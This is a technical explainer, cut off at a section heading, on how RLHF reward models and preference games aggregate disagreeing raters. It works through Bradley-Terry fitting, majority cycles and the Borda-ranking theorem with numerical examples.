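# Aggregating raters who disagree: a single Bradley-Terry score or a preference game

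## What are a reward score and a preference game?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards a goal defined by people's judgements of their behaviour, instead of by a formula that a designer wrote in advance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF's modern form to 2011, when two research groups independently proposed inferring the goal from comparisons between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. This approach suits language models because most people can pick the more tactful of two replies, even though nobody can write down a formula for tact.

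They won't all pick the same one. One rater (the person doing the judging) likes brevity, another wants every caveat spelled out. The developer usually ends up with one model that learns from everyone's choices at once, so somewhere along the way the conflicting choices have to turn into a single pattern of behaviour. The usual method gives each response one number, its Bradley-Terry score, and trains the model towards high numbers. A newer method sets up a game in which two policies compete to produce the response that more raters prefer. (A policy is a rule giving the probability of each response to a prompt; a language model is one.)

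### From a choice to a trained model

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank responses. Fine-tuning on the example answers produced a starting policy, which later steps use as the reference. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so one ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The comparison dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

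From each comparison, the fitting step uses the prompt, the response the rater preferred, and the other response. It doesn't use the rater's identity or reasons. The researchers fitted a reward model to this data, which is a neural network that takes a prompt and a single response and returns a number. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the starting policy so that its responses earned higher numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The method worked well as judged by the contractors, who preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

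### The win rate mixes two things

For a given prompt and two responses, y and y', the win rate P(y ≻ y') is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y'. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) takes the win rate as the basic object, and most of the methods it covers use no other input.

A win rate of 0.8 can come about in more than one way. Start with one person. The standard assumption gives rater i a utility u_i(y) for each response and has the rater choose y over y' with probability

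σ(β[u_i(y) − u_i(y')]), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The parameter β is choice sharpness. At β = 0 the rater picks either response with equal probability, and at high β the rater almost always picks the one with the higher utility. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) justifies this kind of rule on the grounds that human decisions are boundedly rational, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) on the grounds that annotators make mistakes. The win rate is the average of this probability over all raters, so it reflects both each rater's inconsistency and the disagreement between raters.

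Suppose a prompt asks what to do about a sore knee. Response A is short and direct, and response B is long and careful. In the first of two populations of raters, everyone mildly prefers A and would pick it 80% of the time. In the second, 80% of people are certain that A is better and 20% are equally certain that B is. A's win rate is 0.8 in both populations.

Agreement between raters doesn't distinguish the two populations. Two raters from the first population agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and so do two raters from the second. Asking the *same* rater twice would help, provided the rater doesn't simply repeat the first answer from memory. Raters in the first population would then match themselves only 68% of the time, while raters in the second always would.

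Ouyang and colleagues found that their training contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which they considered quite high for so complex a task. That figure doesn't show how much of the remaining 27% came from carelessness and how much from real differences in preference. They also split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the group left out, against 72.4% on contractors whose choices had been used in training. The drop is small, but it would also be small if contractors disagreed and each group had the same mix of tastes. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, because of cost, most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, so disagreement could not appear in most of the data.

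More raters of the same kind would not fix this. Halpern and colleagues point out that with one comparison per rater, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks exactly like one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports the more general result that pairwise preferences alone do not identify the mix of rater types behind them.

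### The Bradley-Terry score

The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that each response has a score r(y) and that score differences determine the win rates:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')) = e^(r(y)) / (e^(r(y)) + e^(r(y'))).

Chess players know the same idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. To fit the scores, one minimises the logistic loss, which is the average over all comparisons of

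−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response)).

The loss on a comparison is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the other one, and it grows as that gap shrinks and then reverses. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change it.

In the knee example, let d be the score of A minus the score of B. Four fifths of the comparisons favour A and one fifth favour B, so the average loss is −0.8 ln σ(d) − 0.2 ln σ(−d). The loss is lowest where its slope, σ(d) − 0.8, is zero. This happens at d = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39.

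The difference between the two fitted scores is 1.39 for both populations, because the loss depends on the choices only through the win rate. In the first population, 1.39 is the gap between each person's utilities for the two options, multiplied by β. In the second, nobody's preference has a strength of 1.39, and the number is the logarithm of the ratio between the number of people who prefer the more popular option and the number who prefer the other.

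A pair of scores can always reproduce the win rate between two responses exactly, unless that rate is 0 or 1, which would need an infinite gap between the scores. Scores for three or more responses can't always match every pair's win rate. If A beats B with a win rate of 0.8 and B beats C with 0.8, fitting both rates requires a gap of 2 ln 4 between A and C, which implies a win rate of 16/17, about 0.94. If the raters prefer A to C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs. Minimizing the loss then gives a compromise, which under ideal conditions ranks the responses in the same order as the Borda rule from voting theory.

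### What training does with the score

The policy is next. Write μ for the reference policy and π for the policy in training. For a given prompt, the standard objective is to choose π so as to maximise

(average of r(y) over responses y from π) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight τ sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a larger τ keeps the policy closer to its reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

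The objective has an exact solution. Define a candidate policy

π̂(y) = μ(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms turns it into τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π̂). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π̂. So the best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/τ) and then rescaled.

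If the reference policy gives the short knee answer and the long one equally often, a score gap of ln 4 makes the trained policy favour A by odds of 4^(1/τ) to 1. At τ = 1 the policy gives A 80% of the time, which happens to match the win rate. At τ = 0.5 the odds are 16 to 1, and at τ = 0.1 they exceed a million to one. In either population, a modest lead among raters can therefore make the trained policy almost certain to give the preferred answer.

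(The letters need care, since papers swap them. Rafailov and colleagues write β for the KL weight. Halpern and colleagues write β for the inverse of the KL weight and η for choice sharpness. Below, τ is always the KL weight and β always choice sharpness.)

Rafailov and colleagues also solved for the score in terms of the policy. If the best policy is the reference times exp(r/τ), then the score equals τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) plus a constant that cancels in every comparison. Substituting that expression into the logistic loss lets one fit the policy directly to the raters' choices, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the engineering much simpler, but it handles disagreement exactly as the Bradley-Terry fit does, as Rafailov and colleagues make explicit.

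### The preference game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses to a prompt and estimates the win rate of one against the other. These estimates don't have to be consistent with a single score for each response, so the model can represent all three knee-style win rates above (0.8, 0.8 and 0.6) without changing them.

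The win rate extends from responses to policies. Let P(π ≻ π') be the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers a response from π to a response from π', averaged over prompts. In the preference game one player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other picks π' and receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). The training target is the policy that solves

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π').

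The first player looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against any opponent. Any policy scores one half against a copy of itself, so its worst result can't exceed one half, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some policy reaches this limit. No other policy beats this equilibrium policy more than half the time. Munos and colleagues also define a version that penalizes each player by τ times its KL divergence from the reference policy.

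Each response has a reward score that stays fixed while the policy trains against it. In a preference game, the payoff is defined for a pair of responses, so it depends on what the opponent produces.

For the sore knee this makes little difference. If one policy gives answer A with probability p and its opponent does so with probability q, the first policy's win rate is 0.5 + 0.3(p − q), so without a penalty it does best by always giving A. The Bradley-Terry method approaches the same policy as τ shrinks towards zero. The game also uses the same pooled 0.8 as the score, so neither method can determine whether a fifth of the raters hold a firm contrary view. The two methods can differ in how they handle disagreement only on prompts with at least three possible responses.

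### Fitting a model as choosing a voting rule

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision when they rank three or more options differently. The rest of this report relies mainly on three of its terms. A response's *Borda score* is its average win rate against the responses that raters compare it with. A *Condorcet winner* is a response that a majority prefers in each one-on-one comparison with another response. In a *majority cycle*, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A.

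The analogy with elections is imperfect. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig examine the differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024), and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) highlights one: an election has a list of separate candidates, whereas a language model's possible outputs form a vast, structured space, and the model that generates them changes as the data come in. Each rater also sees only a tiny part of that space. A theorem about ballots may therefore need extra assumptions before it applies to a trained model.

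If all raters share one standard and make only occasional mistakes, the Bradley-Terry score estimates a real quantity, and more data improves the estimate. If they hold different standards, there may be no common quantity to estimate. The fitting procedure then determines how much each view counts, and reward modelling, in the words of Halpern and colleagues, "becomes a form of preference aggregation". *Differential Voting* (2026) attributes this weighting to the loss function, which defines how the votes combine. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* extends the point to every objective that learns from preferences, including the preference game. A developer whose raters hold different standards is therefore choosing a voting rule along with a model, knowingly or not. This leaves the question of whether the game's rule handles the disagreement better than the score's, or only differently.

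## How do consistent raters form a cycle when pooled?

Once a prompt has three possible responses, the majorities can contradict one another even though every rater is perfectly consistent.

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small kitchen burn, and a language model writes three replies. Reply A is the most accurate, but it is long and only moderately friendly. Reply B is very short and rather curt, and gets most of the facts right. Reply C is kind and of middling length, and it recommends butter. Each rater judges by a single criterion and never slips, which corresponds to a very high choice sharpness β. That gives three groups:

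| Criterion | Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | A ≻ B ≻ C |
| Brevity | 35% | B ≻ C ≻ A |
| Warmth | 25% | C ≻ A ≻ B |

The win rates follow by adding up the groups on each side.

- The accuracy and warmth groups prefer A to B, so P(A ≻ B) = 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.
- The accuracy and brevity groups prefer B to C, so P(B ≻ C) = 0.40 + 0.35 = 0.75.
- The brevity and warmth groups prefer C to A, so P(C ≻ A) = 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60.

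This is a majority cycle. Whichever reply the model gives, most raters would have preferred one of the others. The cycle arises even though no rater's own preferences are circular, because a different group of raters makes up each of the three majorities.

Everyone outside the brevity group prefers A to B, so A's win rate over B is one minus the brevity share. Likewise, B's win rate over C is one minus the warmth share, and C's over A is one minus the accuracy share. All three win rates exceed one half, forming a cycle, exactly when each group contains less than half of the raters. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the same three-group pattern to compare training methods and states the same condition.

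The cycle depends more on how raters rank the replies than on the share of raters in each group. Brevity raters make up 35% of the pool. If reply A were a few words shorter, and brevity raters amounting to 11% of the pool now put it ahead of C, C's win rate over A would drop from 0.60 to 0.49. A would then beat both other replies and become the Condorcet winner.

The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles, now known as Condorcet's paradox, in 1785. Barbaro and Kurella (2025) write in *On the prevalence of Condorcet’s paradox* that the idea then received little attention for nearly 150 years, until Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow made it central to the theory of voting.

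Munos and colleagues give a version with three equally common raters who each assign every response a number:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y₂ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y₃ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, raters 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and raters 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁, so every win rate in the cycle is 2/3. In each pair, two raters favour one response by one point and the third favours the other by two, so the margins cancel and each response averages 5. If the scores meant the same thing for all three raters, the sensible verdict would be a three-way tie. The cycle appears because a pairwise comparison records only which response a rater preferred, not by how much.

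### One person with several criteria

A single rater can produce the same pattern. Suppose she gives the three criteria weights of 40, 35 and 25, and compares two replies at a time, choosing the one favoured by the criteria with the greater total weight. She will always pick A over B, B over C and C over A. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued similarly that no utility function can describe many people's economic preferences, even approximately. He cited circular choices observed in experiments and a theoretical framework that predicts them when people judge by numerous criteria.

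The prediction depends on how the person combines the criteria. If she scores each reply on accuracy, brevity and warmth and adds the weighted scores, each reply has one total, so her preferences can't form a cycle. If she settles each comparison by a single criterion, chosen at random each time with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, her win rates are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60, the same as the divided population's. As with the sore knee, pooled comparisons don't distinguish her from that population.

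People may also switch criteria depending on which pair they are comparing. *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (Bower and Balzano, 2020) models a rater who has one overall ranking but compares two items using only the features on which they differ most. This rater's pairwise choices can cycle despite the overall ranking. The paper's motivating data come from an earlier experiment in which people judged which of two legislative districts had the more compact shape. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons, B beat C in 67%, and A beat C in only 70%. These majorities rank the districts A, B, C, so there is no cycle. But no Bradley-Terry scores can fit these figures, as with the earlier win rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so a poor fit isn't by itself evidence of a cycle.

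Researchers have long disputed whether individuals really have circular preferences. Much of the dispute is about noise, since someone with an ordinary ranking who sometimes answers carelessly will occasionally make a circular set of choices. Some of the stronger evidence for real cycles comes from gambles designed to provoke them. For example, suppose each row of the nine numbers above is a lottery that pays one of its three amounts with equal probability. Each lottery then pays more than the next in the circle with probability 5/9, so the choices of a gambler who always takes the lottery more likely to pay more from each pair will form a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of choice, even after they considered explanations based on noise. Because they designed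 the lotteries to produce cycles, the result shows that people can choose this way but is little evidence of how often they do.

### When a cycle can't form

If more than half the raters share a fixed ranking, they win every pairwise vote, so the majority relation matches their ranking. Two groups of unequal size, each with a fixed strict ranking, therefore can't form a cycle. Groups of equal size can't form one either, because each disagreement is a tie and one response beats another only when everyone agrees. A cycle among raters with fixed rankings requires at least three groups, and only some conflicts among their rankings produce one.

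Cycles are also impossible when preferences are *single-peaked*. This means the responses can be ordered along a line, say from shortest to longest, so that each rater has a favourite point and likes responses less the further they lie from it on either side. Given a short, a medium and a long reply, no such rater puts the medium one last, so anyone who prefers short to medium must rank them short, medium, long. If a majority prefers short to medium, the same people therefore form a majority for short over long, which rules out the cycle in which short beats medium, medium beats long and long beats short. The same argument from the other end rules out the reverse cycle.

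Single-peakedness is a special case of a looser condition called value restriction, which requires any three responses to include one that nobody ranks last, one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks in the middle. The burn example violates this condition because each reply comes first for one group, second for another and last for the third.

Replies that differ in accuracy, length and tone may not lie along one line, and cycles are much harder to rule out in two or more dimensions. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when voters choose among points in a multidimensional space, majority cycles can generally be expected to cover virtually the whole space. A chain of majority votes can then lead from almost any point to almost any other, including points that hardly anyone likes. The theorem assumes a continuum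 of alternatives, so that a suitable next step is always available. Twenty sampled replies to a prompt may well not include the replies needed to form such a chain.

All of these guarantees assume raters with fixed rankings, and noise can defeat them. Suppose 60% of raters lean towards A ≻ B ≻ C but choose inconsistently: they pick A over B 75% of the time, B over C 75% of the time, and A over C 90% of the time. (These figures fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, with equal gaps between the scores.) The other 40% hold the opposite ranking, C ≻ B ≻ A, and never waver. Pooling gives

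- P(A ≻ B) = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so B beats A;
- P(B ≻ C) = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so C beats B;
- P(A ≻ C) = 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54, so A beats C.

Only two groups, one clearly larger, produce this cycle, and both groups' underlying rankings are single-peaked with B in the middle. The larger group loses the two close comparisons because its members often misreport their preference, and wins the third because the gap is wide enough for them to choose reliably. Pooled win rates can therefore contradict the majority of raters, as they do for A and B, where 60% of raters prefer A but the pooled data favour B.

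### Which majorities can a reward represent?

A reward score ranks responses in a single order, so it can't represent a cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, assuming no ties, a reward can capture the majority relation if and only if the responses contain no majority cycle. Capturing the majority relation means giving y a higher reward than y' whenever more than half of raters prefer y to y', which is a much weaker requirement than matching the win rates.

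A reward r can match every pairwise majority only if the majorities contain no cycle, since a cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Conversely, if there are no cycles and no ties, the majorities form a ranking, and assigning rewards in that order matches every majority. The win rates of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 give the ranking A, B, C, because A beats B, B beats C and A beats C.

Liu and colleagues also show that checking for cycles of three responses is enough to detect whether any cycle exists. In a longer cycle, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, and so on back to y₁. If y₃ beats y₁, the first three responses form a cycle. Otherwise y₁ beats y₃, and dropping y₂ leaves a shorter cycle. Repeating this step eventually produces a cycle of three.

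A cycle can leave out the best response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, while a fourth response beats each of them, with win rates of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. No reward can represent all of these majorities, but the fourth response is clearly the most popular.

Liu and colleagues simulated populations of raters ranking three responses, with every combination of shares for the six possible rankings equally likely, and about 6% of the populations had a cycle. They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The simplest version of the theorem assumes *impartial culture*, meaning that each rater independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With at least three raters and n responses, the probability of a cycle is then at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), for some positive constants c₁ and c₂.

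Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so three raters can rank them in 216 combinations, of which 12, or one in 18, form a cycle. If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, random rankings make the groups independent of one another. The probability that no group contains a cycle is then (17/18)^(n/3), which falls exponentially as n grows. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least 43% with 30 responses and above 99% with 300. The real probabilities are higher, because this count ignores triples whose responses come from different groups.

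Impartial culture assumes that people have no tendency to prefer good answers to bad ones. Liu and colleagues recognise that this can be unrealistic and extend the theorem to the *Luce model*, which allows for such a tendency. Each response has a positive weight, and a rater builds a ranking from the top down, at each step picking one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its weight. If the weights stay within fixed bounds, the chance of a cycle still approaches one exponentially as n grows.

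Under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly drawn rater puts i above j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with log λᵢ as the score. The population's win rates therefore can't form a cycle, and a Bradley-Terry reward fits them perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a panel of, say, three or five raters is a small sample, and with enough responses some of its majorities will go against the population's by chance. If the weights are all different and the number of responses is fixed, the cycles disappear as the panel grows. Under impartial culture they never disappear, but only because every win rate in the population is exactly one half, so chance decides every majority however large the panel is.

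Regenwetter and colleagues say that a sample misrepresents the population when the two have different majority preferences. Liu and colleagues' theorems are in effect about this kind of misrepresentation. They show that a small panel's majorities will rarely fit any reward, but they don't support Liu and colleagues' broader conclusion that reward-based training will fail to represent human preferences, because under their own more realistic assumption the reward represents the population's preferences exactly. A cycle would persist with unlimited raters only if their disagreement were structured, as in the burn example, and neither random model includes structured disagreement.

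### How often do cycles occur?

Elections offer the most data on such cycles. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a poll that asked Danish voters to compare possible prime ministers in pairs. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet’s paradox* (Van Deemen, 2014) reviewed the observations up to then and concluded that the paradox's practical importance was still unsettled.

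Barbaro and Kurella have since answered much of this question for national elections. They took surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which respondents rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like, and converted each person's ratings into a ranking. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru's in 2011, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters. They found cycles in 5 of the 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, or 0.06%.

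They also tested whether respondents ranked parties at random, as impartial culture assumes. For 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates, they could reject the hypothesis that every rank was equally likely. Respondents instead gave lower ratings to parties further from their own position on the left–right scale, and their preferences were close to single-peaked.

In the Dutch election of 2017, close results made the order of the leading parties uncertain without making a cycle likely. Among the 938 respondents, the centre-left D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks, so reversing the close results would create a cycle only if both were reversed. The only strict ranking that favours both reversals is GroenLinks, VVD, D66, which puts the party in the ideological middle last. About 5% of respondents held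 that ranking.

It's unclear how far this carries over to a language model's responses, since replies to a question about burns don't compete along a familiar ideological scale as parties do. But in Barbaro and Kurella's factor analysis, nearly half of the elections needed three dimensions to describe voters' ratings, and a further third needed two. Cycles were still almost absent, so having several criteria doesn't guarantee them. A bigger difference is the number of alternatives, because the surveys covered at most nine parties and a language model can produce any number of replies.

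Pásztor and colleagues come closest to measuring cycles among language-model responses. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry reward model to each attribute, counting lower complexity and verbosity as better, and treated each of these five models as a rater with one vote. For each prompt in the validation set, they generated 20 responses, five from each of four language models, and took the majority vote on every pair. For 57% of prompts, the majority preferences contained at least one cycle.

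This figure isn't directly comparable with the much lower one from the elections, because each prompt has twenty responses, which contain 1,140 different sets of three. If each set independently had the same 0.06% chance of a cycle as in the elections, about half of the prompts would contain one. Real cycles won't be independent, so this estimate is rough, but it shows that many prompts can contain a cycle even when cycles are very rare in any given triple. The total of almost 19 million cycles that Pásztor and colleagues counted is even easier to misread, because nearly all of them came from the 2.5% of prompts that had a thousand or more. A third of prompts had between one and nine.

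The other difficulty is that the five "raters" are fitted scores, one for each attribute. Each score gives a consistent ranking, so the cycles do come from pooling rankings that conflict. But they are cycles among criteria, like those of May's single chooser, and they would describe a human population only if people split evenly into groups that each cared about one attribute. The fitted models were also not very accurate. On held-out comparisons, they agreed with the human scores 78% of the time for verbosity, but only 59% to 65% of the time for the other four attributes, where guessing would give 50%. Errors that large add something close to random ranking, the condition most favourable to cycles. Some unknown part of the 57% may therefore come from the models' errors rather than the annotators' judgements.

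Developers often ask one language model to compare the responses of others, and its verdicts can be circular. According to *ELSPR* (2025), recent studies found significant non-transitivity even in a judge as advanced as GPT-4, and the six prompt templates that Xu and colleagues tried in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) brought only limited improvement. *ELSPR* treats the problem as a defect in the judge and proposes a way to reduce it. A single judge's cycles may come from noise or from applying different criteria to different pairs, but they can't come from disagreement between raters. A preference game that takes its payoffs from a model judge will contain the same cycles, but they are not evidence that people disagree in a cyclic way.

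To measure cycles caused by human disagreement, researchers could have many people each compare the same three or more responses in every possible pair. This would show whether each person is consistent, and repeating some of the questions would expose noise in their answers. Counting the choices directly would be more reliable than using a fitted model, because estimation error can create a false cycle in a preference model that estimates each win rate separately, and a reward model can't represent a cycle at all.

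Having too few raters can also hide a real cycle or produce a false one. If a new group of five raters judged each pair of burn replies, their majorities would reproduce the true cycle only 47% of the time. If the population were instead evenly split on all three pairs, it would have no cycle, but the majorities would be three coin flips and would form one 25% of the time. Most comparisons in InstructGPT's training data had only one rater. None of the studies above had enough people judge the same set of language-model responses to tell a real cycle from an accidental one, so they leave open how often pooled human raters form one.

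## What does a Bradley-Terry score do with disagreement?

Regardless of how common majority cycles are, a reward model ranks the three burn replies by giving each a number. With plenty of data and a flexible model, the ranking depends only on each reply's Borda score (its average win rate).

### The Borda theorem

Suppose raters compare every pair of n possible responses to one prompt equally often, and there are enough comparisons for the observed win rates to match the population's. Suppose also that the model can give each response any score, independently of the others. Then the scores r that minimize the average logistic loss satisfy r(y) > r(y') exactly when y has a higher Borda score than y'.

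The proof takes one derivative. For a pair y and z, the slope of the loss with respect to r(y) is the predicted win rate minus the actual one,

σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z),

as in the knee example, where it was σ(d) − 0.8. The score r(y) affects the n − 1 comparisons that involve y, so its total slope is the sum of these differences over every other response z. At the minimum the total is zero, which means that

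sum of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = sum of P(y ≻ z),

with both sums running over every z other than y. Dividing by n − 1 turns the right-hand side into y's Borda score and the left-hand side into its average predicted win rate. So the two averages match for every response.

Adding ½ to both sides for a comparison of y with itself (σ(0) is also ½) makes the left-hand side F(r(y)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(z)) over all n responses z. F is the same function for every response, and it increases with t because σ does. So the response with the larger right-hand side, and hence the higher Borda score, has the higher fitted score.

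This argument holds even if the win rates don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The proof follows Halpern and colleagues, who trace the equality of averages to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and Ford in 1957, but all of them, including Zermelo, assumed the model was correct. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the theorem above in 2009, in a paper on how Zermelo's ranking relates to Borda's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) then stated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They add a small penalty on the squares of the scores, which guarantees a single finite solution even when some win rates are 0 or 1. The penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the left-hand side, and that side still increases with r(y), so the ranking stays the same.

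The theorem carries over to the trained policy, because training multiplies a response's reference probability by a larger factor the higher its score.

### Fitting the burn replies

The burn replies have win rates of 0.65 for A over B, 0.75 for B over C and 0.60 for C over A. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the Borda scores are

- A: (0.65 + 0.40)/2 = 0.525,
- B: (0.35 + 0.75)/2 = 0.55,
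- C: (0.60 + 0.25)/2 = 0.425.

The scores that minimise the loss are about 0.07 for A, 0.13 for B and −0.20 for C, with the arbitrary constant chosen so that they add up to zero. They imply the following win rates.

| Comparison | True win rate | Predicted win rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.65 | 0.483 | 0.167 |
| B over C | 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.167 |
| C over A | 0.60 | 0.433 | 0.167 |

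The averages match, as they should. The model predicts that A beats B 48.3% of the time and C 56.7% of the time, an average of 52.5%.

Reply B comes first even though 65% of raters prefer A to it. When raters have fixed rankings of three replies, a reply's Borda score equals the share of raters who rank it first plus half the share who rank it second. Accuracy raters are the largest group, so A has the most first places (40%, against 35% for B). But those 40% all rank B second, while only 25% of raters rank A second.

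This order contradicts two of the three majorities, since the model predicts narrow majorities for B over A and for A over C. If the data covered only A and B, the same loss would put A ahead. *Differential Voting* says that the logistic loss always recovers the majority's preference when fitted to any single pair, and that the Borda behaviour appears only when one set of scores must fit several pairs.

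Further training amplifies the small gap between A and B, whose Borda score is 0.025 higher. If the reference policy gives the three replies equally often, the trained policy gives B 38% of the time at τ = 1, 65% at τ = 0.1, and more than 99% at τ = 0.01.

### The part that no score can hold

The three errors in the table are equal because, at the minimum, the errors on each response's comparisons cancel. If A's true win rate over B exceeds the prediction by e, then A's true win rate over C must fall short by e, so C's over A exceeds its prediction by e. By the same reasoning at C, B's win rate over C also exceeds its prediction by e. With three responses, the errors always have the same size and run in the same direction around the loop.

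This suggests splitting the win rates into two parts. Subtracting one half from each win rate leaves margins of 0.15 for A over B, 0.25 for B over C and 0.10 for C over A. Their average, 0.167, is the cyclic part. Subtracting that average from each margin leaves the ranking part, which is −0.017, 0.083 and −0.067. These remainders add up to zero, so they can all be reproduced as differences between three numbers, 0.017 for A, 0.033 for B and −0.05 for C. Multiplied by four, these numbers are almost exactly the fitted scores, because the logistic function has a slope of ¼ near zero.

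So the score keeps the ranking part and discards the cyclic part. For larger gaps, this split is approximate because σ is curved, though the errors at each response still cancel exactly. In the burn example, the cyclic part is twice the size of the largest number in the ranking part, but the order of the replies depends only on the ranking part.

Three responses form a majority cycle when the cyclic part outweighs the ranking part on every pair. The cyclic part can also change the winner when the majorities contain no cycle. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Most people rank blue first, so it beats each other colour by three votes to two. But red beats green unanimously, which gives red a Borda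 score of 0.7, against 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green.

Fitting scores to these votes puts red first and predicts that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do. The margins for red over green, green over blue and blue over red are 0.5, −0.1 and 0.1. Their average, the cyclic part, is 0.167, the same as for the burn replies, but the ranking part is now large enough to prevent a cycle.

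If the win rates follow a Bradley-Terry model, they have no cyclic part for the score to discard. Liu and colleagues prove that the top-scoring response is then a Condorcet winner and that the preference game also selects it. So without a KL penalty, the two methods can choose different responses only when Bradley-Terry scores can't fully reproduce the win rates.

### Which pairs the raters see

The theorem assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. Pásztor and colleagues use the three-group pattern to show how much depends on this assumption. Suppose the dataset has no comparisons between A and C. The model fits the two remaining win rates exactly by scoring A 0.62 above B and B 1.10 above C, so A ranks first. Adding those gaps, the model predicts that 85% of raters would prefer A to C, but only 40% do.

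Leaving out a different pair changes the winner:

| Missing comparison | Fitted order |
|---|---|
| None | B, A, C |
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

Any of the three replies can come first, depending on which comparison is left out, even if no rater changes their mind. The two remaining comparisons always fit a ranking, so they give no evidence of a cycle.

A developer doesn't have to omit a pair for this to happen. Raters usually compare responses that a language model has generated, and the model produces some more often than others. Halpern and colleagues state the theorem for this case too. If both responses in a comparison come from the same distribution, the Borda score becomes the average win rate against a response drawn from that distribution. Suppose the model writes A and B 40% of the time each and C only 20% of the time. B then meets C, its easiest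 opponent, less often. Counting a response against itself as a half, the scores become 0.54 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.44 for C, which puts A first. (Near-duplicates have a similar effect, since several versions of one answer count as several opponents.)

InstructGPT's procedure avoids part of the problem because it splits each full ranking into pairs and uses every pair once. But the responses being ranked still depend on the model that generated them.

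### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

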